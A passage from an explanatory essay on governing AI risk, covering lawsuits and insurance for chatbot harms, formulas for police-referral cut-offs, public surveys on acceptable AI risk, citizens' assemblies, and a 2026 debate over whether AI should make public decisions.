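A court's power to obtain chats can also reduce the privacy of people who have done no harm. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, a New York judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, nearly all of them from people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

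### How well courts decide

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them. A lawsuit is one of the few ways to change that, because a judge can order a company to produce its records and its staff to testify under oath. A court can also make the company pay for a victim's care, which a regulator's fine doesn't do.

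Courts are slow. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that involved its Autopilot driver-assistance system. By then, Tesla had replaced the software many times. Tesla had said it couldn't find important data from the car, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer.

A judge also hears only the disputes that somebody brings. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October can represent a wider public than one family can. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separate complaints, which share counsel and long identical passages. Eight courts could therefore answer nearly the same question differently.

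Lawsuits could also lead companies to report far too many people, because wrongly reported users are less likely to sue than bereaved families. Suppose a missed attack costs a company $50 million in damages, and a false report does $5,000 of harm to the user. Under the referral cut-off formula, C/(B + C), a company that paid for both would report anyone with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking. If only one wrongly reported user in 100 won compensation, a false report would cost the company $50 on average, and its cut-off would fall to about 1 in a million.

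In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, each person the software flagged had about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being an attacker. At the first cut-off, the company would have its reviewers narrow the group down before calling anyone. At the second, the company's cheapest option would be to send all 1.2 million names to the police.

Legislators could reduce this imbalance by giving wrongly reported users a fixed payment, or by protecting companies that follow a sound review procedure even when they miss an attacker. Laws that require reports often protect anyone who makes one in good faith. This encourages people to report, but it widens the imbalance by further lowering the legal risk of making a mistaken report.

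### What insurers can and can't do

Insurance can make a company act on the risk of lawsuits before anyone is hurt. Suppose an insurer charges a chatbot company $20 million a year and offers a $4 million discount if human reviewers are on duty day and night. If the reviewers cost $3 million, the company will hire them without a court ordering it to. An insurer can also inspect a company's safeguards, require it to pay the first part of every claim, or refuse to cover it.

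This works only if the insurer can tell a careful company from a careless one. Driverless cars produce enough claims to make that possible, but chatbots have produced few court awards, and some insurers would rather avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. An insurer that does cover a chatbot company will also share the company's bias toward police referrals, because it pays for missed attackers and hardly ever for false alarms.

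Car insurers can predict their costs because most crashes are independent of one another. A faulty AI model could harm thousands of people in the same week, so an insurer that covered many companies using it would face all their claims at once. Claims against a single developer can also exceed its insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. If the 37 Tumbler Ridge claims cost a hypothetical average of $10 million each, they would total $370 million.

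OpenAI could probably pay the difference itself, but nobody could pay for the worst disasters. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have roughly $700 billion in capital, so a catastrophe that did $10 trillion of damage would bankrupt them and the developer long before the victims were fully compensated. An insurer's financial incentive to prevent such a disaster is therefore limited in the same way as the developer's.

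Nuclear power has the same problem. American operators must buy $500 million of insurance for each site and share the cost of a larger accident, up to about $16 billion in total. Congress limited their liability to roughly that amount, so a later Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage beyond it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed using smaller cases to make AI developers pay for disasters that would be too large to compensate. If a failure did $1 million of harm but had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, a court could add $10 million in punitive damages. This would give developers a reason to prevent the disaster while they can still pay. But the award would depend on a probability that no jury could check. The same failure would justify $1 million in punitive damages if the probability were 1 in a million and $1 billion if it were 1 in 1,000.

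## What the public accepts and how it can take part

A jury can say how careful a company should have been, but only in one case and after the harm has happened. Through surveys and public panels, people can say in advance how much risk they would accept and who they want to set the limit.

### How much safer AI has to be

Many people want a machine to be safer than the person it replaces. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu tested this with 499 people in China in a study published in *Risk Analysis*. They showed participants different rates of road deaths, telling one group that people drove the cars and the other that the cars drove themselves. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe for equal shares of the two groups to accept the risk, according to Security Magazine's *Survey Says Self Driving Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities* (2018). That means 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

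Waymo's cars already exceed that ratio for injury crashes on city streets, where the human rate is about 5.6 times theirs, but they have driven too few miles to show whether the same is true for deaths. Yet when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults in February, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car. Gallup found this year that 58% think roads would be safest with all or mostly human drivers, while 19% think they would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars. Only 5% of Pew's respondents had ridden in a driverless car, and many may not know Waymo's record. Pew's question about comfort also didn't mention crash rates, so a regulator can't learn from the answers which rate people would accept.

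People may not be persuaded by evidence that driverless cars are safer than the average driver, because most drivers think they are better than average. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), a paper on attitudes to driverless cars, cites research in which most respondents rated themselves this way. A woman who believes she is three times as safe as the average driver will expect to be less safe in a car that is only twice as safe.

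Some experts hold AI to an even higher standard. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said an AI system that helps diagnose skin cancer should make no more errors than the best dermatologist.

But people don't always hold AI to a stricter standard. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI*, patients with an eye disease that can destroy central vision ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked. It mattered little to them whether a person or an AI made the decision or did the checking. Several commented that doctors shouldn't use AI at all, but the rankings didn't reflect that objection. Unlike commenting, ranking required patients to show what they would give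 up to avoid AI.

The same problem affects surveys about the most advanced AI. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports on a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. That is an easy thing to want. The survey's questions about trade-offs are more informative:

- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
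- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

The second answer is stricter than self-interest would suggest. Even if the catastrophe killed everyone, a person with 40 years left to live would lose 0.4 years on average and gain nearly 20. Those who refused may have been thinking of their children or of people who never agreed to the risk, or they may have doubted the benefits.

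The 4,000 in Noetel's title is less useful. It comes from comparing the risk of death on one flight, about 1 in 30 million, with forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100, the lowest of which is 2%. Simply dividing 2% by the flight risk gives 600,000, so the result depends heavily on how an analyst converts a risk spread over decades into one comparable with the risk of a flight.

### Why acceptance varies

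People accept a risk much more readily when they have consented to it, as Starr's comparison of chosen and imposed risks suggested. A road worker may therefore object to a robotaxi that its passengers are happy to ride in.

People also want humans to keep some control. In a survey by the University of Texas at Austin, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take over a self-driving car manually if something went wrong. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of patients said the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% disagreed. However, control can protect people less than they expect, because a passenger who grabs the wheel in a panic may cause a crash.

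People may accept AI more or less as it becomes familiar. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation* found that drivers' trust in driver-assistance technology grew over the years up to 2025. But *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland before the boom and a similar number after it, found that acceptance fell for decisions such as hiring and releasing prisoners. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. A smaller study of 197 people, *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), may help explain the difference. Frequent users accepted more uses of AI, while people who understood its ethics and limitations accepted fewer. Companies therefore may not be able to rely on familiarity to win public acceptance of their products.

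Finally, people consider what they might gain. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites research in which perceived benefits influenced acceptance more than perceived risks did. Those benefits are often shared unevenly. In *Why (not) use AI?*, people who faced frequent discrimination were less willing to accept AI in professional roles, perhaps because they expected its mistakes to affect them more.

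The number of people exposed to a risk matters as well as the harm to each. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), members of the public considered a scenario in which people used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to resolve legal conflicts. On five-point scales, participants rated the risks 3.02 on average for severity and 3.62 for magnitude, which suggests they expected moderate harm to many people.

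### Who people want to decide

Few people want companies to decide alone. Only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe. When respondents had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Three in four Americans in the Texas survey wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. These results don't show whether people would prefer a regulator, a panel of independent experts or a group of citizens, and someone could reasonably want all three.

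Polls on police referrals need to be interpreted with particular care. *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (El Shennawy, 2026) describes a survey of subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, two months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Asked what a new law on online harms should address, 72% included a duty for chatbot companies to report threats. On a separate question, 77% supported requiring such reports, 10% opposed it and 13% were unsure. The respondents pay for business news and chose to answer, so the results can't be generalized to all Canadians. The article also gives no sample size.

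The question's wording is also a problem. The article refers to "suspected imminent violence", but its chart shows a question about "suspected violence", which would cover far more conversations. Neither version mentions how many harmless users the police would hear about. Respondents could therefore answer yes whether they would accept ten false reports for each true one or 1,000.

Experts prefer to share the decision. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

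| Who should set the thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts also supported taking advice from the public (0.66), but less strongly than from academics (1.43) or from the companies themselves (1.12).

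Developers have done little to find out what the public thinks. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's framework 0% on consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the acceptable level of risk through democratic processes, and that until they do, developers should consult the public themselves.

### How a panel would set a limit

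A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, selected by lottery, who study a question and make recommendations. Canada's planned Digital Safety Commission could ask one to help it write guidelines on police referrals.

The organisers might write to 20,000 randomly selected households, then draw 100 members from the volunteers to match the country in age, sex, region and education. They would need to pay the members, or people with money and free time would fill most of the seats. Even a fair lottery can miss the people with the most at stake. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share of the public did, a panel of 100 would have an 86% chance of including none of them (0.9985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86). The organisers could reserve seats for people who have been through a crisis, or invite them as witnesses.

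Over several weekends, members would hear from police officers, company reviewers, privacy lawyers, bereaved families and people a company had wrongly reported. They would question these witnesses and discuss the evidence in small groups, with a facilitator to stop the most confident people from dominating.

They could then vote on a question that no survey above asked: how many additional harmless people should a company be willing to report in order to report one more future attacker? Suppose the median answer is 30. That makes the benefit of a true report, B, worth 30 times the cost of a false one, C, and the formula for the referral cut-off gives

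C/(30C + C) = 1/31 ≈ 3.2%

If the median were 200, the cut-off would be about 0.5%. The assembly should publish the spread of answers as well as the median, because a group split between 5 and 500 hasn't agreed on a cut-off.

The Commission would have to reply in public by a fixed date, accepting each recommendation or explaining why it rejects it. It could call the members back a year later to see how many reports the police had received and what they had found.

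The members of a multistakeholder panel speak for organisations or groups with an interest in the result. They already know the subject and can start work within weeks. But a company can afford to send a full-time specialist to every meeting, while a small charity may struggle to send anyone. The members also have to bargain, and their compromise may leave people whom no organisation represents worse off.

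*Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* (Choi and Rogers, 2025) reports on a discussion that reached a similar conclusion to the expert survey. Participants agreed that thresholds involve value judgements, which a precise-looking probability can hide, and called for continuous engagement with civil society and the public. They came from AI developers, the nuclear and aviation industries, research groups and the EU's AI Office; the account mentions no ordinary members of the public. One open problem listed by Ziosi and colleagues is how companies can involve affected people in ways that change what the companies do.

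### What real exercises have changed

In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, helped run two citizens' juries on AI. The 36 jurors spent five days weighing more accurate systems against systems whose decisions were easier to explain. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much. The regulator drew on these findings in guidance it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance, which isn't legally binding, advises organisations to consider the setting when they decide what to explain.

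In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules, and later added one of them, on disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. The public had a small influence on the product, but Anthropic chose the question and decided which answers to use.

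Open consultations are cheaper but reach fewer ordinary people. Schuett and colleagues ran one on the OECD's website for about two months in 2024, alongside their expert survey. The consultation attracted 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the survey. Many participants were probably specialists, since they recommended 79 publications and other resources, including 37 academic papers.

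A panel's influence can also be hard to trace. Raman and colleagues wrote their recommendations on intolerable risks after a roundtable in Berkeley and an online workshop, with participants from industry, academia, government and civil society. They note that the participants don't necessarily endorse the result. This is a fair way to gather expertise, but the recommendations don't have the authority of a vote.

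### Objections to public panels

Some participants in the OECD study doubted that the public knows enough about the technology to give useful advice. An assembly would certainly be a poor judge of whether a model can help someone grow a virus, but it can leave that estimate to specialists and decide how much risk is worth taking. Virologists have no special authority on that question. The two tasks are hard to separate completely, because members can't set a sensible limit if they don't grasp the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Organisers can convert such figures into expected deaths or false reports and check that members understand them before voting.

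Whoever presents those figures can influence the answer. An assembly that hears first from a bereaved father may choose a lower cut-off than one that hears first from a man whom police wrongly arrested. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own survey, which may have implied that thresholds were desirable because it never explicitly asked whether they were appropriate. Organisers can reduce the problem by letting opposing sides pick equal numbers of witnesses and by running two separate assemblies. If one recommends a cut-off of 3% and the other 0.1%, the government will know that the method isn't reliable enough to settle the number.

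Governments can also ignore the advice. In France, 150 randomly selected citizens proposed 149 climate measures in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but he rejected three immediately, and Parliament weakened others. A government shouldn't have to adopt every proposal, since voters can remove legislators but not assembly members, but it should have to say what it rejected and why. Without that duty, a company or minister could hold an assembly mainly to delay a decision or make it look democratic.

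The hardest objection concerns people in other countries. OpenAI decided in the United States not to report a user in British Columbia, and a Canadian assembly could not have bound it. Separate national limits make sense for police referrals because police forces and privacy laws differ. They make much less sense for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, since one country's high tolerance for risk would endanger everyone else. An international panel could at least give people in other countries a voice. But no world government exists to carry out its recommendations, and the countries where the leading developers are based could refuse to take part.

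*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that because society has not settled on a level of risk it accepts, AI developers have been able to substitute their own.

### Whether AI should make public decisions

In November 2026 a dispute broke out over whether people should keep making such decisions at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The report relied on unnamed sources and on past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February he had said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

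Supporters of handing decisions over to AI argue that if the evidence shows driverless cars save lives, it is irrational and perhaps unethical to insist on a human driver. The same would apply to an AI that was demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters. In their view, anyone who wants to keep control for its own sake would have to explain to the victims' families why it was worth those deaths.

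Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). He had mixed views on letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which could save many lives but might need limits. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

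Other AI leaders have spoken up for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wants people to have "agency over the future". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since these companies all sell AI that does more and more work without supervision, but that doesn't make the slogans wrong.

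Amodei's line between governing and doing tasks is useful, but some tasks include a public decision. For example, whoever sets the cut-off for reporting chatbot conversations to the police also decides how many harmless people the police will visit. An AI might estimate each user's risk better than any reviewer, but accurate predictions wouldn't show that it had chosen the right number of false reports to accept for each attacker identified, because that number depends on how people value privacy and safety. The driverless-car argument is therefore strongest where people already agree on the goal, such as fewer crashes, and much weaker where they disagree about what to give up for it.

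People could also keep the formal power to decide but lose the ability to use it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. An official who had to approve 700 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day would have about 41 seconds for each, so she could do little more than agree.
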